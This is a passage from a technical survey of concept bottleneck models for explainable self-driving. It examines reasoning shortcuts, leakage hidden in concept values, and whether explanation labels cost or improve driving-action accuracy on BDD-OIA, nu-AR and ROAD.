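Some concepts are so rare that a small sample represents them poorly. "Obstacle: person" has 116 positive examples in the training set, so 126 randomly chosen images would contain about one. The researchers selected at least six positive examples of each concept, but six images cannot show all the ways a pedestrian may block the road.

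Engineers can also use disagreement between models to decide what to label. Suppose one model outputs "red light" for a pedestrian and another outputs "pedestrian", and both choose the right actions. Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which shows that the training data is consistent with either one. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues describe ways to build this kind of uncertainty into a single model. The uncertainty does not correct the concepts, but annotators can use it to find the ones that need labels.

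### Facts hidden in the decimals

Labelling every concept in every image prevents reasoning shortcuts, at least where the labels are good, but it does not prevent information leakage. Suppose a street scene contains a car ahead, and "obstacle: car" is correctly labelled "yes". If the car is far away, turning left is permitted. If it is close, it is not. BDD-OIA has no concept for the distance, but the concept predictor can put it into the value of "obstacle: car":

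| Car ahead | Value of "obstacle: car" | Score for "left", 200 × (0.725 − value) | Probability of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.71 | +3 | 0.95 |
| Close | 0.74 | −3 | 0.05 |

Anyone reading the display would take both values to mean that a car is probably ahead, but the action predictor maps them to opposite actions.

Joint training rewards this. If both values were 0.74, the model could not tell the scenes apart. With equal numbers of each, its best prediction would be a probability of 0.5 for "left", which gives an action loss of 0.69. Lowering one value to 0.71 reduces the action loss to 0.05 and raises the average concept loss by only 0.02. The concept loss would need about 30 times the weight of the action loss before equal values gave a lower total loss.

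Rounding both values to 1 would remove the distance information hidden in them. It would not fix the model that represents pedestrians as red lights, because all of that model's concept values are already 0 or 1.

### Is there a bottleneck at all?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the design. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing in the training objective stops the unit from containing other information too. In principle, a single unit could encode the entire image in the decimal places of its value and still predict its concept perfectly.

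Their remedy adds a penalty that makes each unit predictable from its concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent:

loss = action loss + β × concept loss + γ × (unit's value − target)²

The method also adds random noise to each unit, with a standard deviation of 1. In the example of the car ahead, the values 0.71 and 0.74 correspond to logits of about 0.90 and 1.05. The penalty pulls both toward 3, and the noise hides a difference as small as 0.15. The method needs no labels beyond those an ordinary concept bottleneck uses.

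To measure leakage, the researchers left some properties off the list of concepts. They then calculated what share of the uncertainty about these properties the units removed, beyond what the true concept labels revealed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest version of the remedy.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, limited | Correct answers, ordinary | Correct answers, limited |
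|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple rendered rooms) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The clearest result is from the robot-arm task, where the ordinary bottleneck almost always named an object's shape correctly, even though the listed concepts contain little information about shape. Two other designs, which pass only yes-or-no concept values to the final predictor, were right 24.2 percent of the time. The ordinary bottleneck therefore relied almost entirely on information outside its listed concepts.

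Some of the leaked information was irrelevant to the task. On the rendered rooms, an ordinary bottleneck's units removed 20.6 percent of the uncertainty about the camera's orientation. The remedy reduced this figure to zero. A driving model's concepts could likewise unintentionally encode the weather or the time of day.

The remedy lowered concept accuracy by at most half a percentage point. But it removed very little leakage on CIFAR-10, whose photographs vary more than the rendered scenes. Street images vary at least as much, and Almudévar and colleagues did not test any. A moderate penalty was a better compromise on the birds, where it reduced leakage to 2.8 percent while the model still classified 77.4 percent of the images correctly.

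They argue that a fall in task accuracy should not count against the remedy, because it shows that the model depends less on unnamed information. This is a good reason to distrust the ordinary model's explanation, but it does not justify putting the restricted model in a car. If the unnamed information is the distance to the vehicle ahead, the car needs it. Adding distance to the list of concepts is a better response, though it requires more labelling.

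### Where do concept units look?

Saliency maps offer another check on meaning, since a unit named "traffic light is red" should respond to the traffic light. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that concept units often respond to the wrong parts of an image. Sawada and Nakamura's maps for driving concepts looked reasonable with one backbone but not with another.

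These findings are compatible. A concept label records only whether something is present, not where it is, so a unit can learn from anything that usually accompanies the concept. For example, a unit for red traffic lights can learn from the brake lights of waiting cars. Whether it uses the traffic light itself or the brake lights depends partly on which the backbone's features represent more clearly. Sawada and Nakamura's two backbones, an object detector and a general image classifier, probably represent small objects such as traffic lights differently.

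Either of the failures described above could occur even when the map looks reasonable. A unit's map could highlight the car ahead while the decimals of the unit's value still encode the car's distance. A "red light" unit that also responds to pedestrians would have a convincing map in every image that contains only a traffic light. Exposing this failure would require images with pedestrians and no traffic light.

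### What wrong concepts do in use

A reasoning shortcut may do no harm on familiar roads. The model can choose actions as accurately as one with correct concepts, and in systems such as DeepProbLog its actions still follow the written rules. A carmaker that needs only the actions could ignore the problem, as long as the scenes and rules stay the same.

Confused concepts can cause errors when new rules are added. Besides the ambulance example, Marconato and colleagues describe adding stop signs to a model that already confuses pedestrians with red lights. Since a stop sign also requires a stop, further training may merge it into the same concept. The model would still stop correctly, but the error would affect every later rule that treats pedestrians, red lights and stop signs differently.

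Wrong concepts can also make a sensible intervention dangerous. Suppose the shortcut model stops for a pedestrian and displays "red light". An engineer who sees no red light sets that concept to 0. The value of "pedestrian" is already 0, so the model now outputs "go". Leakage causes a similar problem in the example of the distant car. The engineer, certain there is a car ahead, raises "obstacle: car" from 0.71 to 1. The score for "left" falls from +3 to −55, and the model rules out a permitted turn. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts in an ordinary bottleneck could increase its errors, and they attributed the increase to leakage.

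In a safety argument, a true statement about a concept can be worthless if the concept doesn't mean what its name says. Verification software could prove that the shortcut model always stops when its "pedestrian" concept is 1. The proof would be valid, but the concept is never 1, even when somebody is crossing the road. The assurance case for roadwork signs avoided this problem by requiring a minimum recall for each concept. The shortcut model would fail such a test because its recall for pedestrians is zero. However, the test needs labelled images, and it would not detect the leaked distance, because 0.71 and 0.74 both count as a correct "yes".

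## Why might explanations cost accuracy, and why might they improve it?

A concept that represents only what its name describes can leave out facts that the action depends on, so explanations that use such concepts may reduce accuracy. But the labels that train the concepts also give the model more to learn from, which may improve accuracy.

### What a bottleneck can lose

The case for a cost rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Xu and colleagues cite it against pipelined systems, and it applies to concept bottlenecks too. If X is the image, C the concept values that the model computes from it, and Y the correct action, then

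I(C; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts can't contain more information about the correct action than the image does, and no later calculation can recover what they leave out.

Suppose a model with yes-or-no concepts computes the same values for 1,000 scenes, including "yes" for "obstacle: car". In 400 of them the left lane is free and going left is allowed, while in the other 600 the lane is occupied. The action predictor receives the same input every time, so it has to give the same output. Always predicting "no" for going left is wrong in 400 scenes and always predicting "yes" is wrong in 600, so no amount of training data can bring the error on these scenes below 40 percent. A black-box model could get every scene right by using the part of the image that shows the lane.

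Adding the concept "left lane is free" removes the error, provided the model predicts it correctly. If the model gets the concept wrong in one scene in ten, it also gets the action wrong in one in ten.

F1 reverses the ranking of the two answers. Always answering "no" scores 0 for "left", and always answering "yes" scores 0.57.

Under the inequality, a bottleneck may lose information, but not necessarily useful information. The two sides are equal if the concepts keep everything in the image that bears on the action, so the color of a parked car can be dropped without harm. The inequality also holds for every layer of a black box, which discards most of the image in reducing it to four action probabilities. But people chose what a concept bottleneck keeps, and they may have forgotten the free lane. Soft concept values can still carry the missing fact through leakage, which restores accuracy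 but weakens the explanation.

### What concept labels can teach

The inequality applies to the best possible predictor, but real models learn from limited data. BDD-OIA has 16,082 training images. A network given only the label "stop" has to learn which of the many things in the image mattered. Xu and colleagues argue that an additional label for the red light makes this much easier.

Koh and colleagues worked out the possible gain for a simple case, in which every relationship is linear and the target depends on the input only through the concepts. They compared the excess error of an independently trained bottleneck with that of a direct model, meaning the error beyond what even the best predictor would make. With a very large training set,

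excess error of bottleneck ÷ excess error of direct model ≤ ((k ÷ d) × action noise + concept noise) ÷ (action noise + concept noise)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and noise is the variance that the model cannot predict. With 21 concepts and 2,048 image features, k ÷ d is about 0.01. If the concepts have a tenth as much noise as the action, the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the direct model's excess error. If they have as much noise as the action, it has at most about half. Concepts therefore help most when there are few of them and people can label them reliably. The formula assumes that no concept is missing, so it does not cover the free-lane example.

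On the knee x-rays, a sequentially trained bottleneck needed about a quarter of the data to match a black box trained on all of it. On the bird images, the jointly trained bottleneck was only slightly more accurate than the black box when data was scarce. *CoT Information* (2025) develops a similar theory for models that learn from written reasoning steps as well as final answers, and finds that the steps can make learning faster.

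The gain from concept labels should be largest for rare actions. Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and the car may change to the left lane only if that lane is free (1,000 images) and the lane marking is dashed (500 images). If the two conditions are unrelated, both hold in only about 50 images. With action labels alone, the network has to learn about lanes and markings from those 50, which may also share accidental features such as sunshine or a wide road. Concept labels give it 1,000 examples of a free lane and 500 of a dashed marking, mostly from scenes where the car could not change lane. The action predictor then only has to learn that both conditions are necessary. If the car has to stop in 5,000 of the images, those may be enough to learn "stop" without concept labels.

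Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds to test how accidental features mislead a model. Each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The black box misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2 percent. A concept such as a black wing belongs to many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues caution that other concepts or other changes might not give the same benefit.

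The argument about rare actions depends on the concepts being more common than the action, which is not always true in BDD-OIA. Going left is permissible in 5,902 images, but the published counts for the six "left" explanations range from 150 to 885. Going right is permissible in 6,541 images, and the counts for the "right" explanations range from 2,161 to 6,081. If these doubtful counts are correct, concept labels should help more with going right than with going left.

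### Labels, bottlenecks and readable concepts

Researchers who ask whether explanations cost accuracy may be making any of three comparisons:

| Models compared | What differs | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black box and parallel explanation head | Concept labels | Whether the labels help the model learn |
| Parallel explanation head and concept bottleneck | The route to the action | Whether forcing the decision through concepts costs accuracy |
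| Plain bottleneck and one whose concepts carry extra information | How much of the concept layer people can read | How much accuracy depends on unnamed information |

A concept bottleneck model learns from concept labels that a black box doesn't use, and it must choose the driving action based on the concepts it predicts. When the two models are compared directly, accuracy gained from the extra labels can hide accuracy lost to the bottleneck.

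Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, studied the effect of the route mathematically, for linear networks with one hidden layer. The expected error after n training examples is roughly λ ÷ n, where λ depends on the design. For a bottleneck with N inputs, K concepts and M outputs,

λ = (M + N) × K ÷ 2

With 10 inputs, 3 concepts and 1 output, λ is 16.5 for the concept bottleneck, while the formula for an ordinary network with three hidden units gives 5. The bottleneck's error includes its mistakes on the concepts, which the ordinary network does not predict, so a network that predicts the concepts and the output in parallel is a fairer comparison. Its λ is also 16.5 with three hidden units, and 17.5 with five. In this example, the larger error comes from having more to predict, not from the bottleneck.

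Hayashi and Sawada (2024) later proved in *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)* that labelling only some of the concepts gives a lower error than labelling all of them. This supports the idea behind CBM-AUC, which Sawada helped to develop. But the lower error may have a similar cause, since a model with fewer labelled concepts has fewer labels to predict.

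Koh and colleagues' experiments separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the bottleneck. The x-ray error is measured in grades on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Concept labels | Action depends only on concepts | X-ray error | Wrong bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | no | no | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Parallel concept output | yes | no | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Joint concept bottleneck | yes | yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |

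The labels reduced the error on both tasks. Adding the bottleneck raised the bird error by 3.7 points but did not raise the x-ray error. A likely reason is that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts nearly define it. Traffic rules similarly define some driving decisions, such as stopping at a red light, but they do not define whether a gap in traffic is large enough.

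Accuracy on the birds fell only when the units had to match the concepts, so the number of units does not explain the loss. The black box in the table also has a layer with one unit per concept, but without concept labels. Removing that layer left its errors almost unchanged, at 0.443 on the x-rays and 17.3 percent on the birds. Koh and colleagues call their bottlenecks competitive with black boxes, which is fair for the x-rays, but on the birds the gap of 2.4 points is larger than the variation between training runs.

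Even that gap probably understates the accuracy lost when a model uses only the named bird concepts. Koh and colleagues gave every image of a species the same concept labels, so the list of labels works as a code for the species. A model that recognizes the species can fill in the whole list, including the color of a leg hidden behind a branch. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers on the concepts that annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one identified only 37.5 percent of the birds correctly, while common concept models exceed 70 percent. The annotations are noisy, and better ones might raise that figure, but much of the usual accuracy seems to come from information that the concepts do not name. BDD-OIA labels each image separately, which rules out this particular code.

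### Giving each concept more numbers

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, found a significant trade-off in plain bottlenecks, especially when the list of concepts was incomplete. Their remedy represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. The network computes one list for the concept being present and another for its being absent, then mixes them according to the concept's probability p:

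concept = p × (list for "present") + (1 − p) × (list for "absent")

Suppose p for "obstacle: car" is 0.9 in two scenes, and the list for "absent" is (0, 0) in both. If the list for "present" is (2, 1) when the car is far away and (2, −1) when it is close, the mixed lists are (1.8, 0.9) and (1.8, −0.9). The action predictor can use the second number to predict whether going left is possible. A person can still correct the concept by setting p to 0 or 1, and the model learns to respond to such corrections through random ones made during training.

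On an artificial task with incomplete concepts, this design was up to 45 points more accurate than plain bottlenecks. On photographs of faces with only six labelled concepts, it was 5 points more accurate than a black box of the same capacity. This result fits the argument that concept labels help a model learn.

However, wider concepts are harder to read. In the example, a person sees 0.9 in both scenes and has no name for the number that decides the action. Debot and Marra therefore count the lists as a side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues defend the lists' readability with a test that groups images with similar lists and checks whether each group shares the same concept label. A high score shows that a list contains the concept, but the list may also contain other information. In their plots for "has white wings", birds of the same species lie close together, so the lists also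 contain information about species. Saralajew and colleagues could not reconstruct such a model's predictions from its visible concept values, and covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed those values. Concept embedding models combine high accuracy with useful corrections, but their named concepts explain only part of the decision.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors as input, yet a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offenses was about as accurate on data from a Florida county.

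Rudin also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A benchmark cannot measure this gain, because everyone trains on the same data. An engineer working with BDD-OIA might gain more from correcting the suspicious "rider" and "car" labels than from changing the network.

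Rudin's argument is strongest for data whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage on images, and claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy. CW-Net's planner receives the positions and speeds of road users, so its input is closer to data with meaningful columns than raw pixels are. For certain high-stakes decisions, Rudin suggests banning black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists, or at least making companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

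Researchers still disagree about whether explanations reduce accuracy. *Improving Explanations* (2026) summarizes the critics' view that the trade-off is "theoretically sound" but rare in practice. Some recent measurements show one, however. *Clarity* (2026) reports that concept bottlenecks of several designs often achieved high accuracy at the expense of correct concepts. In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), a model that judged pain from sheep's faces through eight concept values scored 0.524 for agreement with the correct labels (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), while a version without explanations scored 0.609. The size of the difference is uncertain because the scores varied between test rounds.

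Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and report readable language models that match equivalent opaque ones. They require a readable model's concepts to mean what the user takes them to mean and to fully determine its output, and the rule that combines them to be simple enough to follow. A model that meets these conditions can still be highly accurate, but its accuracy depends on its list of concepts. In the free-lane example, such a model cannot choose correctly every time until somebody adds the missing concept.

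## How much accuracy have explainable driving models lost or gained in tests?

The best-known evidence that explanations can make a driving model more accurate comes from Xu and colleagues, whose 2020 network predicts actions and explanations in parallel. They trained it several times, changing only the weight given to explanation errors, and it predicted actions more accurately when that weight was higher.

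### A network with a parallel explanation head

The network begins with the object detector Faster R-CNN, which Xu and colleagues trained on BDD100K and then froze. A separate global module condenses the whole scene into a smaller set of features. The network joins these to the features of each detected object, so a van's effect on the output can depend on where it is.

A selector scores all the objects and keeps the ten highest-scoring ones. Nobody labelled which objects mattered, so the selector learns this from errors in the predicted actions and explanations. The final layers turn the ten objects' features into 4 action probabilities and 21 explanation probabilities.

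As in a concept bottleneck, λ is the weight of the explanation loss. At 0 the explanation labels have no effect, and at 1 both losses count equally. The F1 scores were:

| F1 score | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.783 | 0.819 | 0.784 | 0.829 |
| Stop | 0.758 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| Left | 0.419 | 0.504 | 0.562 | 0.630 |
| Right | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.634 |
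| Actions, mean | 0.632 | 0.672 | 0.686 | 0.718 |
| Actions, overall | 0.675 | 0.696 | 0.709 | 0.734 |
| Explanations, overall | – | 0.329 | 0.371 | 0.422 |

Weighting explanations and actions equally in training raised the mean F1 for actions by 0.086 and the overall F1 by 0.059. Explanations were no less accurate when the network also learned actions, since a network trained on explanations alone scored 0.418. Explanation labels helped more than object features did. A network with the labels but only scene features reached a mean F1 of 0.679, compared with 0.632 for the complete network without the labels.

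About 60 percent of the gain in mean F1 came from "left", whose F1 rose from 0.419 to 0.630. Xu and colleagues attribute this to turns having fewer examples, which makes it easier for a network to learn accidental features. That fits the theory that concept labels help most with rare actions. Judging by the published label counts, however, "right" should have gained more, because the explanations for "left" seemed to be much rarer.

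Those counts are probably attached to the wrong explanations, since the figures for cars and riders are implausible. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* lists the same numbers in a different order, with 5,381 cases of a car as the obstacle and 233 of a rider. In that order, the six explanations for "left" total 13,809 cases and the six for "right" total 13,668, so there is no longer a reason to expect a larger gain for "right".

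Xu and colleagues report one score per setting, with no range over repeated runs. As λ increases, the "forward" score rises to 0.819, falls to 0.784 and rises again to 0.829, which gives a rough idea of the noise. A difference of three or four hundredths could therefore be chance. The gain on "left" is several times larger, and that score rises at every step.

Even a real gain in F1 may not mean that the network has become better at distinguishing images where a left turn is permitted. If a network gives "left" a probability of 0.4 in every image where the move is permitted and 0.1 in all the others, it separates the images perfectly, but at the usual threshold of 0.5 it never predicts "left" and its F1 is 0. Training that raises both probabilities could greatly improve F1 without improving the separation. Scores at several thresholds would show whether the separation had improved.

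The test also doesn't show that the labels helped *because* they were reasons. With explanations, each image has 25 yes-or-no labels instead of 4, and other labels might have helped as well. Training the network to predict BDD100K's lane-marking and drivable-area labels instead of the explanations would be a useful comparison.

### A much smaller gain in a newer network

The multi-scale attention model, published in May 2026, provides a second test of the same kind. Its image network had already learned to assign every pixel of a street scene to a category. The model combines features from three depths of that network to use both fine details and the wider scene. It reverses the order of a concept bottleneck by predicting the actions first, then feeding the four action probabilities into the part that predicts the explanations.

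| λ | Actions, mean F1 | Actions, overall F1 | Explanations, mean F1 | Explanations, overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.698 | 0.713 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.351 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.710 | 0.384 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.563 |

Here equal weight raised the mean F1 for actions by 0.009 and lowered the overall F1 by 0.003. Changing the size of one small component unrelated to explanations moved the overall F1 by more, between 0.710 and 0.721. The explanation labels therefore had no measurable effect on overall F1 and at most a slight benefit for mean F1, though the paper describes the effect as small but positive.

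The two networks differ most without explanation labels, when the newer one scores 0.698 and Xu and colleagues' older one scores 0.632, so the newer network had less to gain. It had already learned from pixel-level labels what roads, cars and sidewalks look like, which may have taught it some of what the older network learned from explanations. Its training also gave errors on "left" and "right" twice the weight of errors on other actions, which makes "yes" answers for turns more likely. Explanation labels may help mainly when a network has had little other help, but nobody has tested this by adding the pixel-level training and the extra weights to the older network one at a time.

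In another experiment, the explanation part of the 2026 model received the true action labels, and its overall F1 rose to 0.607. Knowing the correct action makes some explanations much easier to guess. For example, if the car may not go forward, "traffic light is green" is unlikely. A model can therefore raise its explanation score by working backwards from the action, without using more of the scene.

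### Scores from different papers

Most papers on BDD-OIA compare their own score with scores copied from earlier papers, rather than training the same model with and without explanations. For instance, *Development and testing of an image transformer for explainable autonomous driving systems* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adopted λ = 1 from Xu and colleagues and did not test a version without explanations. Its model does not have to select objects because it uses a transformer layer, which lets every part of the image influence every other part.

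The table brings together the F1 scores from these papers. "2020 network" is the one by Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Explanation labels | What determines the action | Actions, mean | Actions, overall | Explanations, mean | Explanations, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box in the C-SENN comparison | no | image features | 0.367 | – | – | – |
| ResNet-101 | yes | image features | 0.392 | 0.601 | 0.180 | 0.331 |
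| 2020 network, λ = 0 | no | image features | 0.632 | 0.675 | – | – |
| 2020 network, scene features only | yes | image features | 0.679 | 0.704 | 0.206 | 0.419 |
| 2020 network, complete | yes | image features | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.208 | 0.422 |
| Concept bottleneck | yes | labelled concepts | 0.610 | 0.661 | 0.292 | 0.412 |
| C-SENN | no | unlabelled concepts | 0.618 | – | – | – |
| CBM-AUC | yes | both kinds of concept | 0.658 | 0.704 | 0.342 | 0.522 |
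| Image transformer, 2021 | yes | image features | 0.750 | 0.729 | 0.644 | 0.525 |
| Multi-scale model, 2026, λ = 0 | no | image features | 0.698 | 0.713 | – | – |
| Multi-scale model, 2026, λ = 1 | yes | image features | 0.707 | 0.710 | 0.384 | 0.551 |

Whether C-SENN gained accuracy depends on which black box it is compared with. It scored 0.618, and Sawada and Nakamura concluded that forming concepts improved accuracy because the black box they tested scored 0.367. But the 2020 network without explanation labels, also a black box, scored slightly higher than C-SENN, at 0.632, so we can't conclude from C-SENN's score that concepts help.

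The weaker black box is a poor baseline. A program that ignores the image and answers "yes" to all four actions has a recall of 1, and its precision for each action is the share of images in which that action is permitted. If those shares are the same in the test images as in the whole dataset, its F1 is 0.71 for "forward", 0.63 for "stop", 0.41 for "left" and 0.44 for "right", a mean of 0.55. The black box in the C-SENN comparison scored 0.540 for "forward" and 0.367 on average. ResNet-101 and M-SENN (0.539) also fall below 0.55.

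ResNet-101 and the black box in the C-SENN comparison have F1 scores of only 0.10 to 0.15 on the turns, probably because they almost always answer "no" to them. The networks may still have learned something about turns, and a lower threshold might raise their F1 considerably. But the published scores are too low to be evidence of what a black box can do.

Sawada and Nakamura compare CBM-AUC with a model they call "Global", but the scores they give for it, a mean F1 of 0.392 and an overall F1 of 0.601, are those of ResNet-101. They describe Global as using the same simple scene module as CBM-AUC. ResNet-101 was trained on ordinary photographs, and Xu and colleagues shrank the street images from 720 by 1,280 pixels to 224 by 224 to fit it, which reduces a traffic light 12 pixels wide to about 2. CBM-AUC uses features from a detector trained on street scenes, so it had a large advantage unrelated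 to concepts.

### What the bottleneck itself seems to cost

The version of the 2020 network that uses only scene features is a much better match for CBM-AUC. Both use a frozen Faster R-CNN and a similar scene module, and both learn from the explanation labels. The main difference is that CBM-AUC predicts the action through 30 concepts, while the 2020 network predicts it directly from the features.

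| F1 for actions | Direct route | Concept bottleneck | CBM-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.820 | 0.795 | 0.803 |
| Stop | 0.777 | 0.732 | 0.751 |
| Left and right, average | 0.560 | 0.457 | 0.538 |
| Mean F1 | 0.679 | 0.610 | 0.658 |
| Overall F1 | 0.704 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

CBM-AUC and the direct route have the same overall F1 for driving decisions, and their mean F1 differs by 0.021. This suggests that a model can base its decisions on a layer of concepts with little loss of accuracy, provided some of those concepts are unlabelled. CBM-AUC also predicts the explanations better, with an overall F1 of 0.522 against 0.419 for the direct route.

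The plain concept bottleneck's mean F1 is 0.069 below that of the direct route, mostly because of the turns, which the 21 explanations describe poorly. On these figures, the nine unlabelled concepts and the image-dependent weights recover about two-thirds of the difference. They also make the decision harder to explain, so CBM-AUC's result does not show that a model can use fully readable concepts without losing accuracy.

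None of these differences is certain. The features are similar but not identical, because Sawada and Nakamura added a layer after the scene module. They also tried several optimizers, learning rates and loss weights, whereas Xu and colleagues report one set of training settings. Without repeated runs on BDD-OIA, the difference of 0.021 could be chance, and even the 0.069 could partly reflect tuning. Sawada and Nakamura caution that the scores are not directly comparable. Marconato and colleagues later reported a mean action F1 of 0.708 for CBM-AUC, rather than 0.658. This change of 0.050, whether from retraining or from computing F1 differently, is larger than CBM-AUC's lead over the plain bottleneck.

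A small experiment could settle the question by training a black box, a parallel explanation head, a plain bottleneck and CBM-AUC perhaps five times each, with the same frozen features, data split and amount of tuning.

### Later scores on BDD-OIA and nu-AR

The image transformer has the highest mean F1 for actions in the table, 0.750, but its overall F1 is slightly below that of the complete 2020 network. Dong and colleagues probably also computed some of their scores differently. One of their weaker models has a mean F1 of 0.482 for explanations but an overall F1 of 0.047. Averaging the F1 of the "yes" and "no" answers, as Marconato and colleagues may have done, could produce this gap. If so, the transformer's 0.644 for explanations can't be taken as better than the 2026 model's 0.384, and its action score may be inflated too.

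The transformer's more reliable result comes from a comparison within the paper. Using the same image features, the model scored 0.750 for actions and 0.644 for explanations with the transformer layer, and 0.706 and 0.561 without it. Both versions learned from the explanation labels, so the improvement shows what the layer adds but doesn't measure how explaining affects accuracy.

Apart from the transformer's, action scores have barely changed since 2020. The comparison in the multi-scale paper includes NLE-DM, a 2023 model that uses pixel-level scene categories, with a mean F1 of 0.723. It also includes ABIM, which models relations between objects in the scene, with action scores of 0.718 and 0.734. Those scores match the 2020 network's to three decimals, which is unlikely to happen by chance with a different model. Explanation scores improved much more over the same period, from a mean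 F1 of 0.208 to 0.384.

Faulty labels may be lowering the action scores. The multi-scale paper shows an image in which the annotators marked a right turn as allowed although snow, a sidewalk and a person were in the way. The model predicted that the turn was not allowed, which counted as an error. The researchers plan to relabel the data, which might change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

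Scores for individual explanations also differ widely from the average. The 2026 model usually recognizes common reasons for stopping, scoring 0.795 for a red traffic light and 0.602 for a car as the obstacle. It almost never recognizes unusual ones, scoring 0.114 for a rider and 0 for three rare explanations, including "front car turning left".

The researchers propose a joint F1 score that gives credit only when the action and the reason are both correct and fit together. They list 33 acceptable pairs. For example, "Obstacles on the left lane" can go with moving forward, stopping or turning right, but not with turning left. The 2026 model reached an overall joint F1 of 0.487, compared with 0.462 for NLE-DM. F1 is not a share of cases, although the paper interprets 0.487 as the share with the right decision for the right reason. A fitting pair also does not prove that the reason produced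 the action, because this model predicts the action first.

The same paper tests three models on nu-AR, a set of 1,502 images from the nuScenes driving data with the same 4 actions and 21 explanations.

| F1 score | 2020 network | NLE-DM | Multi-scale model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, mean | 0.738 | 0.688 | 0.718 |
| Actions, overall | 0.777 | 0.722 | 0.739 |
| Explanations, mean | 0.216 | 0.308 | 0.347 |
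| Explanations, overall | 0.396 | 0.499 | 0.584 |

Of the three models, the oldest chose actions best and explained them worst. A model can therefore explain its actions better without choosing them better, but three models are too few to establish a trade-off. The explanation scores are also rough, because eight of the 21 explanations have ten or fewer examples in nu-AR, including two that have none. The 2026 model scored 0 on all eight.

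### Black boxes and bottlenecks on the ROAD dataset

In the master's thesis *A Concept-Based Explainable AI Approach to Action Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Politecnico di Torino), Iorio (2025) compared black boxes with concept bottlenecks on driving videos from the ROAD dataset. The concepts describe who is doing what and where, such as a car moving away in the vehicle's own lane. 3D-RetinaNet, a pretrained video network, predicts these concepts, and a small network predicts the vehicle's action from them. Iorio tried two small networks, a multilayer perceptron and a transformer, and trained both on the annotators' concepts, a method called independent training.

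The scores below are averages over three training runs, for the best configuration of each model.

| Model | Input to the final decision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, black box | one image | 0.641 | 0.292 |
| Bottleneck with plain network | predicted concepts | 0.664 | 0.192 |
| Bottleneck with transformer | predicted concepts | 0.617 | 0.157 |
| Plain network | true concepts | 0.715 | 0.233 |
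| Transformer | true concepts | 0.700 | 0.265 |
| Video black box | eight images | 0.938 | 0.491 |

Iorio concludes that explainability lowered performance by about 12 to 15 percent. This is a drop of 12 to 15 points in F1, comparing the best single run of each model. On average, the drop was 10 points for the plain network and about 13 for the transformer. However, the bottleneck with the plain network had slightly higher accuracy than ResNet-50, doing better on common actions and worse on rare ones. About 70 percent of the training frames are labeled "move". If the test data were similar, a program that always answered "move" would be more accurate than ResNet-50 or either bottleneck.

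In the rows with true concepts, the plain network's F1 rises from 0.192 to 0.233, which closes less than half of the gap to ResNet-50. The rest of the gap must come from information that the concepts lack or from the small network's failure to use them well. The transformer gained more, from 0.157 to 0.265, so most of its loss came from mistakes in the predicted concepts. Its training included no such mistakes. Sequential training, which uses predicted concepts from the start, might have reduced the problem.

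All the single-image models did much worse on new videos than on held-out frames from the training data. ResNet-50 with the same settings as in the table fell from 98 to 64 percent accuracy, and the plain network with true concepts fell from 91 to 72 percent. The second model's smaller drop fits the idea that concepts keep a model from learning accidental features of particular videos, but people supplied these concepts, and predicted ones would be less reliable.

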